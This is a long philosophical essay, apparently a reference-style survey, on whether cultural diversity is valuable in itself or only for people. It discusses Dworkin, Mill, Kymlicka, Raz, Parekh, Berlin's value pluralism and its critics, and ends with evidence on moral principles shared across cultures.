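Most of these explanations depend on the idea that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone, which is impossible on the person-affecting view. Heyd notes that Brian Barry was following Daniel Weinstock when he asked for whom a more diverse world is richer. On Barry and Weinstock's view, it makes little sense to rank two unrelated societies by their diversity, because they consist of different people who would appreciate different things.

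In Levy's case, the former members of the minority gain. Outsiders might lose something if they miss the songs and the food, but we can stipulate that no outsider was interested. Weinstock and Barry would then find nothing to regret. Livermore doesn't answer them, since he assumes that the person-affecting view is either false or can be suitably revised.

Dworkin offers an answer. According to Heyd, he thinks it would be a "cosmic shame" if we caused a species to die out, even if it had no aesthetic or scientific value for us. Dworkin (1993) sets out the theory behind this in *Life's Dominion*, a book on abortion and euthanasia. He distinguishes sacred things from things that are "incrementally good", meaning that the more of them there are, the better. Most people treat human life as sacred. They think it terrible when a child dies, but they don't think the world is worse off for every child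 that nobody conceives. In Dworkin's view, an early death is bad because it wastes what nature and people have already put into a life. This would explain why a teenager's death seems worse than a baby's, although the baby loses more years.

The same reasoning could explain the regret about losing a culture. Generations have put effort into its language and stories, and it would be a shame to waste that effort, even if there is no reason to want more cultures than we have. A replacement culture wouldn't help, because the effort that went into the old one would still be wasted. The argument suits cultures better than species, since people did put effort into creating cultures.

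Dworkin's idea of waste is hard to apply to cultures. He measures waste against the natural course of a life, so a death in old age wastes relatively little. Cultures have no natural lifespan, so it is hard to say whether a culture that ends after two thousand years was cut short. He also says that he is describing common convictions about art and nature, not defending them, and allows that they may all be "inconsistent superstitions". Weinstock and Barry could therefore accept his description of how people feel and still ask who is worse off.

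Their view is hard to hold without exceptions, though. Suppose a policy changes who is born, and the people born have much worse lives than those who would otherwise have existed. The policy isn't worse for them, because without it they wouldn't exist, but the outcome still seems worse. Derek Parfit, who made this "non-identity problem" famous, responded by comparing how well people's lives go, whoever they are. Attfield (2011), in *Sober, Environmentalists, Species, and Ignorance*, argues that this response can support preserving species without an appeal to beauty. But it doesn't support preserving Levy's minority culture, because everyone's life goes at least as well after the machine as before. Someone can therefore reject the strict person-affecting view and still think that the machine does no harm. To disagree, Dworkin needs the stronger claim that an outcome can be worse even if every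 life in it, whoever lives it, goes at least as well.

That claim is no easier to prove than the intrinsic value of variety, and it relies on the same kind of intuition. Even if true, it wouldn't justify banning the machine. The London Review of Books' review of *Life's Dominion* explains that, on Dworkin's view, destroying something valuable in this way is always regrettable, "even if this is sometimes the lesser of two evils".

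### The Yiddish newspapers

Cultures usually disappear between generations, when parents stop passing them on. People who want a culture to continue often appeal to the interests of the children, and Heyd uses the Yiddish press in America to show what is wrong with this. The first generation of Jewish immigrants from eastern Europe had an interest in Yiddish newspapers. Their children would have wanted the newspapers, and been sorry to lose them, only if they had grown up reading Yiddish. They grew up reading English instead, so they had no interest in Yiddish newspapers and didn't miss them. The children's interest therefore can't be the reason for passing the culture on, since they will have that interest only if their parents do pass it on.

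The example is convincing about preferences, but it doesn't show that the choice makes no difference to the children. Unlike in Parfit's problem, the same children exist either way, so we can compare how well their lives would go. A girl who reads only English might find a better job, while one who knows Yiddish can talk to her grandmother, and one who learns both languages can do both. Which is best will vary from family to family, and it may be assimilation. Heyd accepts that assimilation can be in a group's interest when its culture is losing vitality, but adds that it is often hard to tell this kind of decline from the effects of outside pressure, which can't be in the members' interest. In Levy's thought experiment we stipulate that people are willing, but in real cases we would need to know what would have happened to them if they had refused.

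Cochlear implants, which can give deaf children access to sound, raise a similar problem. Many Deaf people consider themselves a linguistic minority with its own culture, and *Hearing Parents' Voices* calls the threat to that community's existence one of the strongest arguments against implants. According to *Bioethics and medical/legal considerations on cochlear implants in children*, Levy holds that letting Deaf culture perish poses no ethical problem if cultures have only instrumental value, but that it should not perish if they have intrinsic value.

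Neither conclusion follows so directly. Even if Deaf culture is valuable only for what it does for people, Deaf adults benefit greatly from it and will be worse off as the community shrinks and they have fewer people to sign with. This therefore isn't a real-life version of the machine. And if Deaf culture has intrinsic value, that value may be too small to justify withholding an implant from a child who would benefit. The interests of Deaf adults are a firmer reason to support sign language and Deaf schools, and doing so doesn't require keeping any child from hearing.

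## How does cultural variety benefit the people who live with it?

Brian Barry asks for whom a more diverse world is richer. The answer is easy if variety improves the lives of the people who live with it. It might give them ways of life that suit them, make them freer, or show them what their own culture lacks. Each of these would benefit someone, so even people who hold the person-affecting view can accept them.

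### Coats, boots and ways of life

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argues that unless ways of life vary as people do, people will miss their fair share of happiness and never fully develop their abilities. People differ in what they enjoy, in what hurts them and in the conditions under which they develop, so a way of life that keeps one person cheerful and active may crush another. Mill compares finding a suitable life to finding a coat or a pair of boots that fits. A man needs to have them made to his measure or have a whole warehouse to choose from, and Mill doubts that it is any easier to fit him with a life.

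Mill also thinks people are too fallible to know in advance which ways of life are good, so they should be free to try "experiments of living" as long as they don't injure others. Everyone can then see how the experiments turn out. He admits that few of them would improve on established practice if others copied them, but he thinks society would stagnate without those few.

These two arguments are in some tension, because the more people differ, the less they can learn from each other's successes. Suppose there are ten equally common temperaments, and each thrives in only one of ten ways of life. A successful experiment is then useful mainly to the tenth of the population who resemble the experimenter. That is still a large benefit, but because each experiment helps fewer people, a society of very different people needs more of them. The argument from experiments might also stop applying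 one day, since Mill calls diversity a good until people are much better at recognising all sides of the truth. Even then, people with different temperaments would still need different ways of life.

The main difficulty is that Mill defends variety among individuals, and cultures can get in its way. He regards custom as a constant obstacle to human improvement, and a culture consists largely of customs. He thinks customs are worth consulting as evidence of what other people have learned, but their experience may have been too narrow, or what suited them may not suit us. Even if a custom is good and suits us, we don't exercise our judgement by following it merely because it is the custom.

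In the example of the ten temperaments, the benefit of having many cultures depends on whether people can leave the one they were born into. In a society with one culture and one accepted way of life, a tenth of the people are well suited to the lives they lead. If the society instead has ten cultures, each with a different way of life but the same mix of temperaments, and nobody may leave the culture of their birth, the share is still a tenth. If people can move freely, everyone can find a suitable life, but everyone could also find one in a single culture that accepted all ten ways of life.

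This is a little unfair to closed cultures. Upbringing shapes temperament, and a child who grows up among fishermen may come to love the sea. People who can't leave may also notice how their neighbours live and persuade their own community to change. Mill remarks that we usually first notice the imperfections of our own type when we meet someone unlike us. Still, his argument about coats and boots supports giving each person a wide range of lives to choose from, and several cultures provide this only if people can leave or change them. Similarly, Heyd argues that someone who wants to test the limits of human experience needs many options, but that a single rich culture can supply them.

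### Choosing within a culture

Mill treats culture mostly as a constraint on choice. In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), Will Kymlicka argues that people couldn't choose without a culture, because a societal culture provides the options and "also makes them meaningful to us" (quoted in Ashcroft, *Liberalism, Culture, and Contextual Meaning*, 2014).

Kymlicka starts from the idea that free people choose how to live and can later change their minds. To choose well, they must judge which practices are worth taking part in, which requires understanding what those practices mean. They learn these meanings from a shared language and history, so they need a culture. Members of a minority whose culture is weakening therefore find it harder to live freely, through no choice of their own. Kymlicka concludes that a state that treats its citizens as equals should support minority cultures, for example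 through self-government or special political representation.

The philosopher Joseph Raz reaches a similar conclusion in *Multiculturalism* from the nature of options. He points out that a player who moves a rook diagonally isn't freer than other chess players, because he isn't playing chess. A child can invent her own game, but only because her culture already recognises inventing games as an activity, and she can't invent everything in her life. Being a doctor, a friend or a parent involves many more unwritten rules than chess, and people learn them by growing up among others who follow them. Raz calls the whole web of these overlapping practices a culture. He adds that a shared culture helps parents and children stay close, and that most people's sense of who they are depends partly on their culture.

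As Heyd describes Raz's view, options must also be worthwhile and sufficiently distinct. A choice among forty brands of toothpaste, or between two humiliating jobs, adds little to anyone's freedom. Heyd complains that Raz describes the range of worthwhile options in terms of human virtues but doesn't indicate how wide it should be. He also points out that lives expressing very different virtues often belong to the same culture. One country may have nurses, soldiers, monks and comedians, and a young person there can choose among these lives without any contact with another culture.

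The argument from freedom shows that everyone needs a culture, but not that there should be many. Similarly, every child needs a first language, but it doesn't follow that children are better off if their neighbours speak different ones. If everyone in a country belonged to one flourishing culture with plenty of worthwhile options, they would have everything that Kymlicka thinks freedom requires. Patten (1999), in *The autonomy argument for liberal nationalism*, mentions only one culture when describing the argument, on which autonomous choice presupposes "a rich and healthy national culture".

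The argument supports keeping several cultures only where several already exist, because people can't easily exchange one for another. Raz notes that adults have a limited ability to make a home in a new culture, especially if it is very different from their own and they are forced to move. A government that breaks up a minority's culture may therefore leave its members without any culture in which they can live well. This is a strong reason to protect minorities from losing their cultures, but it doesn't make a society with one culture worse than a society with ten.

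Raz accepts these limits. He recommends multiculturalism where several stable communities can and want to continue, but not where immigrants from each culture are few or don't want to remain separate. He denies that it is "a policy fostering variety for its own sake". He also sees nothing wrong with assimilation that is gradual, uncoerced and not the result of disrespect. So a society could go from ten cultures to one over several generations without anyone losing what Raz thinks people need.

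Courtois (2008), in *A Liberal Defence of the Intrinsic Value of Cultures*, considers Kymlicka's account too weak to protect minorities, because a minority culture may be expensive to support and children raised in it may have much better prospects in the majority culture. Courtois therefore wants liberals to regard cultures as intrinsically valuable, but he thinks they have this value only to the extent that they contribute to people's well-being and autonomy. Value that depends on this contribution isn't intrinsic in the strict sense. Even if Courtois has found a better reason to protect existing cultures, he hasn't given people who already have a good culture any reason to want more cultures.

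### Lives built from fragments

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron doubts that people need to belong to a particular culture. His article *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992) takes its picture of the modern self from an essay by the novelist Salman Rushdie. One example, which Ashcroft quotes, is a San Franciscan of Irish ancestry who learns Spanish, eats Chinese food and wears clothes made in Korea. This person also uses Japanese equipment to listen to a Maori princess singing Verdi arias, follows Ukrainian politics and practises Buddhist meditation.

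Waldron seems to accept that options get their meaning from cultures, but he denies that they must all get it from the same culture. A person can understand opera through its Italian history and meditation through Buddhist teaching without belonging to any culture that contains both. On this view, people need access to a variety of stories and roles. According to Ashcroft, it follows that minorities could claim freedom from interference, as religious groups do, but not the active support that Kymlicka wants for them.

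A defender of Kymlicka might reply that the San Franciscan does have a single culture, that of modern urban America, which includes opera and Chinese restaurants. Waldron answers that if everything available to a person counts as part of one culture, it is trivially true that people live in one. Ashcroft adds that we would end up giving each person a separate culture. This seems right, and the same difficulty arose in counting the cultures of a city with a hundred immigrant communities.

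The example is less convincing as a model for everyone. The San Franciscan presumably speaks the majority's language fluently and has money and education, which make it easier to sample other cultures. If the Cantonese clubs and newspapers close, other cultures won't replace them for an elderly immigrant who speaks only Cantonese. The San Franciscan also relies on less cosmopolitan people to teach meditation and bring up children in Spanish. If everyone sampled other people's traditions and nobody handed any on, there would eventually be fewer to sample, although mixing traditions also produces new ones.

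Waldron's objection weakens the case for securing each person's own culture, but it suggests a better case for variety, because people can take fragments from many cultures only if many cultures exist. Ashcroft similarly thinks a liberal defence of multiculturalism should stress people's access to cultural diversity rather than the security of their own culture.

*Liberal Multiculturalism Reconsidered* offers another reason why freedom might require more than one culture. It argues that people can fully evaluate their values only if they can compare them with those of other cultures. Kymlicka holds that free people must be able to revise their aims, so if this argument is right, they need other cultures as well as their own. But full evaluation is a demanding standard. Most religious people commit to their religion without first comparing it with several others, and we don't usually call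 them unfree. It is easier to believe that comparison helps people evaluate their values, which is all that Bhikhu Parekh's argument requires.

### What each culture leaves out

Parekh thinks that no culture develops all human capacities or expresses all human values. He writes in *What is multiculturalism?* that people also see the world from within some culture. They can criticise it and overcome some of its influence, but never all of it, so they are tempted to mistake its way of life for the only sensible one. They can learn from other cultures what their own has neglected. Parekh concludes that, other things being equal, people's lives are likely to be richer if they have access to other cultures.

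Parekh applies the argument to liberalism, the political tradition of Mill, Raz and Kymlicka. He admires liberals for valuing dignity, liberty, equality and critical thought, but he thinks liberalism neglects solidarity, rootedness, humility and contentment. A liberal who spends time in a village where people value these things may see what is missing from her own life, even if she doesn't want to move there.

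For this reason, Parekh's case for variety is wider than the argument from freedom. Heyd explains that a neighbouring culture is rarely a real option for most of us, so it adds little to the lives we can choose from. But it can still give us a critical view of our own culture, which means that variety may benefit even people who only ever live in one.

Parekh claims only that no culture is worthless and none is perfect. He denies that all cultures are equally rich, that they all deserve equal respect and that each is good for its members, and he thinks we can compare and criticise them. He also accepts that people can lead a good life within their own culture. He thinks a community that prefers to keep to itself should be free to do so if it meets the basic conditions of a good society.

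Even if every culture is incomplete, it doesn't follow that a given pair will complete each other, because both may neglect the same things. Some human capacities are also better left undeveloped, such as the capacity for cruelty. Suppose there are ten capacities worth developing, and each culture has an even chance of developing any one of them, independently of other cultures. On average, *n* cultures will then develop

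$$10 \times \left(1 - \frac{1}{2^n}\right)$$

of the ten between them. One culture develops 5 on average, two develop 7.5 and three develop 8.75. The second culture adds 2.5, but the tenth adds only about 0.01. Real cultures aren't independent, since neighbours borrow from each other, so a nearby culture will often add less than these figures suggest and a very different one may add more. Parekh's argument thus supports having several cultures that differ considerably, rather than as many as possible. His opponents can also fairly ask who decides which capacities are worth developing, since people will tend to use the standards of their own culture.

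Heyd's suggestion that one rich culture may offer enough variety is a more serious objection. It is harder to answer if, as Parekh insists, every culture is internally plural, a continuing conversation between different traditions of thought. People may then be able to learn the limits of their way of life from dissenters, old books and their grandparents, without another culture.

People who share a culture can learn a lot by disagreeing with each other, but they may still share assumptions that none of them notices. In a country where nearly all old people live alone or in care homes, citizens might argue for years about how to pay for the homes. It may take a family from elsewhere, with three generations in one house, to make them ask whether so many old people need to live apart from their children. Sometimes a local will raise the question, perhaps because they remember when families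 there lived that way too. But people from another culture are more likely to raise it, because they didn't grow up taking the local answer for granted.

The example also shows that the other culture needn't be in the same country, since a traveller could have met the family abroad. Heyd notes that Parekh's argument applies to distant cultures and to cultures that nobody could now join, and he sees this kind of encounter as part of the deep value of tourism. A book about ancient Greece will do for some purposes. But living people can tell an observer that he has misunderstood them, and neighbours have more chances to do so than people he meets on a two-week holiday. Parekh's argument therefore gives some support to variety within a society, but more to variety across the world, together with the means to travel and read.

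Whether people learn from these encounters is a question of fact, and Raz gives a reason to doubt that they do. Someone who values patient thought may admire a distant culture that values quick and decisive action, because it poses no threat to him. When his neighbors live that way, he begins to wonder whether he chose correctly. They look down on his slowness as indecision, and he is inclined to look down on them in turn. Raz thinks people can appreciate the other way of life in the abstract but never quite lose their hostility to it. He also observes that living among other cultures often makes a group more repressive, because its members feel insecure and turn inward.

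This fits Parekh's view that closed cultures feel threatened by others and avoid contact with them, and that a culture can be at ease with differences outside it only if it is at ease with those within it. If he is right, the benefit he describes goes mainly to people who are already fairly open-minded, and the people who most need to see their culture's limits are the least likely to look for them.

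Some readers think Parekh values cultural diversity for more than these benefits. In a review of Parekh's *Rethinking multiculturalism*, Rainer Bauböck takes the book's central idea to be that cultural diversity is an intrinsic value. Baum and Owe trace this interpretation to Parekh's claims that diversity gives people more perspectives and opportunities and helps them reflect on their own culture, and that dialogue between cultures is easier in a society that embraces diversity. They reply that these reasons are all instrumental, since each concerns how diversity helps individuals live better or societies work better.

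Baum and Owe are right about the reasons. Even if awareness of other ways of life is itself part of a good life, as a defender of Bauböck's reading might say, other cultures are then valuable as a means to that awareness. If people could become just as self-aware by reading novels, the reasons that Baum and Owe list would no longer favour a world with many cultures. Those reasons also give variety almost no value where communities live side by side but ignore each other, however many cultures there are.

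## If there are many values, should there be many cultures?

Parekh claims that no culture expresses every human value, and so he asks what people can learn from each other. Other philosophers have argued more directly that the nature of values makes cultural variety good. Most of them start from the value pluralism of Isaiah Berlin (1909–97), a British philosopher and historian of ideas.

Berlin's opponents were monists, who think that every moral question has one true answer and that all the answers fit together. He thought monism contradicted ordinary experience and was dangerous, because people who believe in a perfect society may sacrifice anything to reach it. On his view, some good things exclude others by their nature. The political theorist George Crowder (2017), in *The Philosophy of History*, gives the example of single and married life. A single woman is free to move to Lisbon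 without asking anyone, while a married woman has someone who has promised to share her life. Nobody can have both goods in full, even with unlimited time, because promising to share a life means giving up some of the freedom to leave without asking.

Berlin also held that some values are incommensurable, so no common scale can weigh them and no rule puts one above the other in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* notes that he sometimes seems to deny that such values can be compared at all, which would make choosing between them arbitrary. More often he thinks that the circumstances can settle the choice. In Crowder's example, a trial judge has good reason to put justice before loyalty, while a mother at her child's football match has good reason to put loyalty first.

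Berlin traced this idea partly to Johann Gottfried Herder, an eighteenth-century German philosopher who thought that each people has its own ideals and its own form of happiness. Other scholars doubt that Herder was really a pluralist, because he believed in a divine unity behind the variety. Herder was also writing about whole peoples, while the conflicts that interested Berlin can occur within a single culture or even a single person. Sophocles's Antigone has to choose between her brother and her city, and Jean-Paul Sartre wrote about a student who had to choose between his mother and the Free French. This difference matters a great deal to whether there should be many cultures.

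### From many values to many cultures

The argument from pluralism to cultural diversity can be set out in four steps:

1. There are many genuine values, and they don't reduce to one.
2. Some of them conflict, so no single life or culture can realise them all.
3. Different cultures realise different values, so several cultures realise more values than one does.
4. Therefore, it is better to have more cultures.

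The conclusion follows only if we add the premise that it is better for more values to be realised. Someone could accept the other premises and still think it makes no difference how many values are realised, as long as people live well by some of them.

The philosopher Bernard Williams supplied the missing premise in his introduction to a collection of Berlin's essays. He argued that a society that tends towards a single value neglects or suppresses other genuine ones, so "More, to this extent, must mean better" (quoted in Crowder 2006, *Value Pluralism and Communitarianism*). But Williams didn't think every combination of values would work. He added that "some become very pale in too much pluralistic company" (quoted in Boutland's 2017 thesis on this debate).

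If values have no common scale, it isn't obvious what it means to realise "more" of them. Suppose one society realises honour and mercy, and another realises liberty, equality and knowledge. The second realises one more value than the first, but that is a reason to prefer it only if all the values count equally, which a pluralist can't assume.

Some societies can be compared without counting. In *Liberal Pluralism*, a review of a book by William Galston, Leslie Green notes that one political arrangement can be better than another on some incommensurable values and worse on none. If the second society also had as much honour and mercy as the first, it would be better on any pluralist's view. Within one society this will be rare, because values conflict. People who gain the liberty to ignore insults, for example, will probably care less about honour.

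Examples are easier to find across the world. If a few families settle an empty island and live by a value that everyone else neglects, other cultures can carry on much as before. Williams's premise is most plausible in a case like this, although it still matters whether the families are happy there.

### Crowder changes his mind

Crowder now defends an argument of this kind, but he first criticized such arguments. In the early 1990s he asked whether pluralism supports liberalism and the priority liberalism gives to individual rights. Some liberals had argued that pluralism supports a value such as tolerance or diversity, which in turn supports liberalism. Crowder examined six such values in a 1994 article. He denied that pluralism supports diversity, partly because pluralists themselves must regard diversity as only one value among others, so they can always ask, "why not the illiberal option?"

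In *Pluralism and Liberalism*, Berlin and Williams (1994) replied that Crowder had confused two claims. Pluralists deny that reason requires one value to win every conflict, but they don't deny that reason can help resolve a particular conflict. Reasonable people can discuss whether loyalty matters more than justice in a given case, and they may come to agree. Similarly, pluralists can argue that variety is especially important while accepting that other things are important too. They would contradict their pluralism only if they claimed that variety overrides everything else.

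This reply clears pluralists of inconsistency, but it doesn't give them a reason to want variety. It would work just as well for a pluralist who thought solidarity especially important and wanted everyone to live the same way. Berlin and Williams might not have minded, since they thought Crowder's whole discussion too abstract and preferred to judge liberalism by its historical record.

Crowder's view had begun to shift by 1996, and in *Liberalism and Value Pluralism* (2002) he reversed it. In Boutland's account of the new argument, each basic value contributes to human well-being and none is inherently superior to the rest, so each has an equal claim on us until a particular situation forces us to choose. We should therefore promote as many of them as the situation allows. By 2015 Crowder was also stressing coherence, because a society that tried to pursue everything at once would fall apart.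 In his view, a good society lets its members pursue as wide a range of ends as it can, and narrows that range only for good reasons. This rules out theocracy and fascism, which allow too few values, and any system in which no norms take priority over others.

The later version is better because it only puts the burden of proof on those who would leave a value out, and doesn't require anyone to count values. For example, a town council would need a good reason to close the only theatre to pay for a clinic, though it may have one.

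### Many ways to live well

The philosopher Robert Talisse criticises several arguments of this kind in *Does Value Pluralism Entail Liberalism?* (2010) and thinks that none can work. His main objection is that pluralism only describes what values are like, and no description is enough to establish what we should promote. Crowder answers that his argument starts from the judgement that certain things are good for people, not from a bare fact, so it moves from one claim about value to another.

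According to Boutland, Talisse thinks this misses the point and compares Crowder's mistake to one of Aristotle's. Aristotle observes that every activity aims at some good, then concludes that all activities aim at the same good. Crowder observes that many values can help people flourish, then concludes that a society should promote many values. But people may be able to flourish where only a few values are available. Similarly, many diets are healthy, but a village that has only ever eaten one of them may be in excellent health.

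Talisse also asks what "better" could mean in Williams's premise. If a society with more values is better because its members have more liberty, the pluralist has ranked liberty above other values. Talisse imagines a museum that has only the most important Impressionist paintings and a much larger one that covers the whole history of art. The larger museum is better only if we have already decided what museums are for, such as teaching visitors about many periods. If we judge all museums by their diversity, we treat diversity as the supreme value, and pluralists deny that there is one.

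Ye (2016), in *To Infer Liberalism from Value Pluralism*, replies that Talisse expects too much of practical reasoning. The fact that a child is drowning doesn't logically imply that a passer-by who can swim should save her, but any decent person will draw that conclusion, because decent people already care about children's lives. Ye is right that we reason this way all the time, but nearly everyone wants the child to live, while far fewer people already want as many values as possible to be realised, which is the point in dispute.

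Boutland thinks those who accuse pluralists of contradiction overlook the difference between the values of a life and the values of an institution. The rule of law is a good feature of a state, but nobody adopts it as a way of living. We can therefore say that a state should have certain political values without ranking the life of a monk above that of a soldier. If diversity is a political value, a pluralist can favour it consistently. This fits Baum and Owe's view that diversity belongs to a collection and not to its members. But political values conflict too, and a state that promotes diversity may lose some solidarity, so the pluralist still has to explain why diversity should take priority.

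Talisse therefore seems right that pluralism isn't enough by itself, though the premises it needs are not hard to believe. One is Mill's observation that different people thrive in different ways of life, so a society with few values will leave some members with a life that doesn't suit them. Crowder suggests another. He thinks we should keep many options open because we can't know for certain which are the good ones, as Dimova-Cookson (2021) explains in *The problem of value pluralism*, a review of his book of the same name. Either premise makes the argument much more convincing. But both concern what people need or don't know, so they make variety valuable as a means. If everyone had the same temperament and knew which life suited it, neither premise would give them a reason to want more values than that life contained.

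### Must a pluralist be a liberal?

John Gray, the best-known pluralist critic of liberalism, accepts Berlin's pluralism but thinks it undermines Berlin's politics. If liberty is one incommensurable good among others, a society that gives it a low priority isn't necessarily worse than one that puts it first. Gray argues that there are many legitimate ways of combining the goods, and therefore many legitimate cultures. When goods conflict, people can choose between them rationally only by considering the part each plays in a particular way of life. A liberal culture therefore has no special standing. Gray later conceded that an appeal to tradition won't settle everything, since traditions conflict with each other.

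William Galston agrees with Gray that pluralism is a poor basis for a liberalism built on personal autonomy, the ideal that Kymlicka and Raz defend. According to Weinstock's *Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration*, Gray concludes that we should reject liberalism altogether, while Galston replaces autonomy with toleration. Galston's *Liberal Pluralism* (2002) defines liberalism as "the protection of legitimate diversity". He thinks a liberal state should let people live by their own ideas of what gives life meaning, even if they choose to live in groups that care little for liberty.

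Galston replies to Gray that pluralism allows people to choose a narrow life for themselves but doesn't entitle them to force it on anyone else, and Green agrees. A woman may join a strict religious order and obey its every rule. If she loses her faith, the order can't justify keeping her by pointing out that obedience is a genuine value, because the values she would now prefer to live by are genuine too. Groups must therefore give their members a real chance to leave, not just a legal right to.

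The reply works against groups that imprison their members, but it doesn't establish that a state must be neutral between ways of life. Talisse thinks a state can consistently promote one way of life while making no claim about the worth of the others. Children are also a problem for Galston's argument, because they haven't chosen anything. Green points out that leaving school is different from taking somebody else out of it. Green also doubts that toleration needs pluralism, since Mill, a utilitarian, argued for tolerating Mormon polygamy.

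Crowder argues, against Galston, that people can't make much use of the right to leave a group unless they have learned to question its way of life. He therefore thinks a liberal state should encourage personal autonomy within groups as well as toleration between them. This would probably increase variety within each culture, but some cultures that depend on obedience might not survive.

### Varied values or varied cultures?

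Gray and Crowder both think that pluralism supports diversity, but they mean different things by "diversity". Gray means a diversity of cultures. Crowder replies that pluralists believe values are incommensurable, not whole cultures. Cultures can't be wholly incommensurable if they share some basic goods, as Berlin thought they do. Crowder concludes that pluralists should primarily want a diversity of values. Some traditions leave room for many values and others for few, so he doesn't think every tradition deserves protection whatever it contains.

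A region can have much of one kind of diversity and little of the other. Suppose five peoples of equal size live on five islands. They speak unrelated languages, worship different gods and cook different food, but they all rank honour first. They consider anyone who forgives an insult a coward, and they let only people of high rank speak in public or question what the elders teach. Nobody admires a man who is happy with a modest place in life. Courage and loyalty flourish on all five islands because honour requires them. On the mainland, everyone speaks one language and keeps the same festivals. Some families there live by a strict code of honour, but there are also hospitals known for their mercy, workshops whose members are all equal, universities, and villages where people are content with what they have.

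| | Cultures | Values that people live by | Number of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five islands | 5 | honour, courage, loyalty | 3 |
| The islands, after a sixth people like the others arrives | 6 | honour, courage, loyalty | 3 |
| The mainland | 1 | honour, courage, loyalty, mercy, equality, free enquiry, contentment | 7 |

The sixth people add a culture but no new value. One of the islands could also come to admire mercy, which would add a value while the number of cultures stayed the same. So the premise that different cultures realise different values is false of these islands, and how far it is true of real cultures must be checked case by case. Someone who values languages and festivals for their own sake may still prefer the islands, but value pluralism does not support that preference.

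Dimova-Cookson doubts that values and cultures can be separated so neatly. She argues that a value is a compound that people arrive at by adjusting conflicting demands. Honour among people who live by fishing may then be quite different from honour among people who prize poetry. If we count each island's version of each value separately, the five islands have fifteen values and the mainland has seven. Boutland reports that Crowder partly accommodates this, since he thinks a society is better still if it offers several interpretations of the same basic goods. But a fifth kind of honour won't help an islander who needs forgiveness for a terrible mistake. It seems reasonable to care more about whether a society lacks a value entirely than whether it lacks one more version of a value it already has.

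Dimova-Cookson also points out that people can practise values only within some way of life, and that traditional and even authoritarian cultures sustain some values. This is a good reason not to treat cultures as incidental to values. It supports protecting a culture that is the only one still sustaining something valuable, but it gives much less support to protecting all five islands, since any one of them would preserve their kind of honour. Her remaining objection is that cultures may be incommensurable too, so we should be slow to call other people's ways of life inferior. That may be good advice, but Crowder doesn't need an overall ranking of cultures to notice that the islands have no place for mercy.

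Policies that protect one kind of diversity may reduce the other. Crowder calls the market one of the major sources of value diversity, but says it favours self-reliance and competition over solidarity. France, however, campaigned at UNESCO to shield cultural goods from free trade. If one of the islands imported a popular film about a girl who forgives her father's killer, its culture might become more like everyone else's, but more of its people might come to value mercy.

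The case for several cultures is stronger when a value needs a whole society to support it. Baltzly (2014), in *Four Strikes for Pluralist Liberalism (And Two Cheers for Classical Liberalism)*, gives the example of chivalry, which may have made the lives of some medieval aristocrats go much better. A person in a modern democracy can hold doors open and keep his promises, but he can't live a life of courtly virtue, because that requires a society with fixed ranks. No single society, however varied, can fully realise both chivalry and equality, but two separate societies could realise one each. In this case, pluralism gives some reason to want more than one culture. But the peasants in the courtly society would bear the burden of supporting the knights' way of life, and might well prefer a world without chivalry.

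## Do all cultures share a core of moral principles?

Berlin thought that cultures have some basic goods in common. Many people who welcome cultural variety hope that every culture also shares a core of moral principles. This could mean that every culture accepts the principles, which anthropologists can investigate. It could also mean that the principles bind every culture, including any that rejects them, which no survey can settle.

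A moral principle that all cultures accept is not necessarily valid for everyone, or vice versa. Almost every large society of the ancient world accepted slavery. If the few exceptions had accepted it too, slavery would still have been wrong. And the Romans could have had a duty not to enslave people even though few of them believed in it.

When people who have never met arrive at the same principle, their agreement is still some reason to think it sound, just as a story is more believable when several witnesses tell it independently. The evidence is weaker if something else explains the agreement. For example, societies without the principle may have died out, or older men may have made the rules everywhere.

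### The Greeks and the Callatiae

It isn't always obvious whether two cultures accept the same principle. The Greek historian Herodotus (3.38) tells how the Persian king Darius asked some Greeks what he would have to pay them to eat the bodies of their dead fathers. They said no sum would be enough. Darius then asked some Callatiae, an Indian people who did eat their dead fathers, what they would take to burn the bodies instead. They cried out and begged him not to say such things.

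Herodotus concludes, quoting the poet Pindar, that custom is king over all. Later readers have often drawn a different lesson, that the two peoples shared a principle. Both cared deeply about how sons treat their fathers' bodies, and each refused to do what it saw as a terrible insult to the dead. This is an interpretation, since Herodotus doesn't report their reasons, but their horror is hard to explain in any other way.

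A moral principle leads to a practice only when combined with other beliefs. Suppose the Greeks believed that fire released the dead, while the Callatiae believed that a father lived on in the children who ate him. The principle "honour your dead parents" would then require Greeks to burn their fathers and Callatiae to eat theirs. A Greek who kept his Greek beliefs but ate his father would break the principle, even though a Callatian who did the same would be following it. This kind of diversity is easy to welcome, because each people can keep its custom without the other giving up anything it values.

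But almost any two practices will fit the same principle if we make it vague enough. Both peoples did what they thought was right, for instance, but so does nearly everyone. A shared principle is only interesting if it rules something out. The duty to honour the dead does, since a son who left his father's body in a ditch out of laziness would presumably have shocked both groups.

### Seven rules in sixty societies

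In 1690 John Locke wrote that almost every moral rule is slighted or condemned by some whole society. But David Hume thought that people in all nations and ages had admired justice, courage and friendship. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested the two claims against anthropologists' records and concluded that "Hume was right, and Locke was wrong".

They begin with a theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, which are situations where everyone can gain if people behave in the right way. Using game theory, the mathematical study of such situations, they identify seven kinds of cooperative behaviour. These are helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting other people's property. The theory predicts that people will consider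 all seven morally good wherever they occur.

The researchers used a large archive of ethnographies, which are detailed descriptions of societies by people who have lived in them. They collected 3,460 paragraphs on ethics and norms from a standard sample of 60 societies in six regions, each with at least 1,200 pages of material. Two researchers read every paragraph and noted whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third person, who didn't know the hypothesis, checked the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant, and the three resolved every disagreement by discussion. They found 962 moral judgements of the behaviours, of which 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of the Pacific, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs showed the Chuuk approving of respect for property.

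This is good evidence against Locke, but it is weaker than 961 out of 962 sounds. The coders had instructions to count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. An anthropologist could easily use either phrase without reporting what anyone thought was good, so the method was more likely to find praise than blame.

The researchers also did not find all seven rules in every society. They found approval in 264 of the 420 combinations of a society and a rule, or 63%, and no judgement either way in the other 156. They found approval of respect for property in 54 of the 60 societies, but of dividing disputed resources in only 9. The second figure is low partly because they counted a division only if it settled or prevented a dispute, though the third coder had at first included sharing in general.

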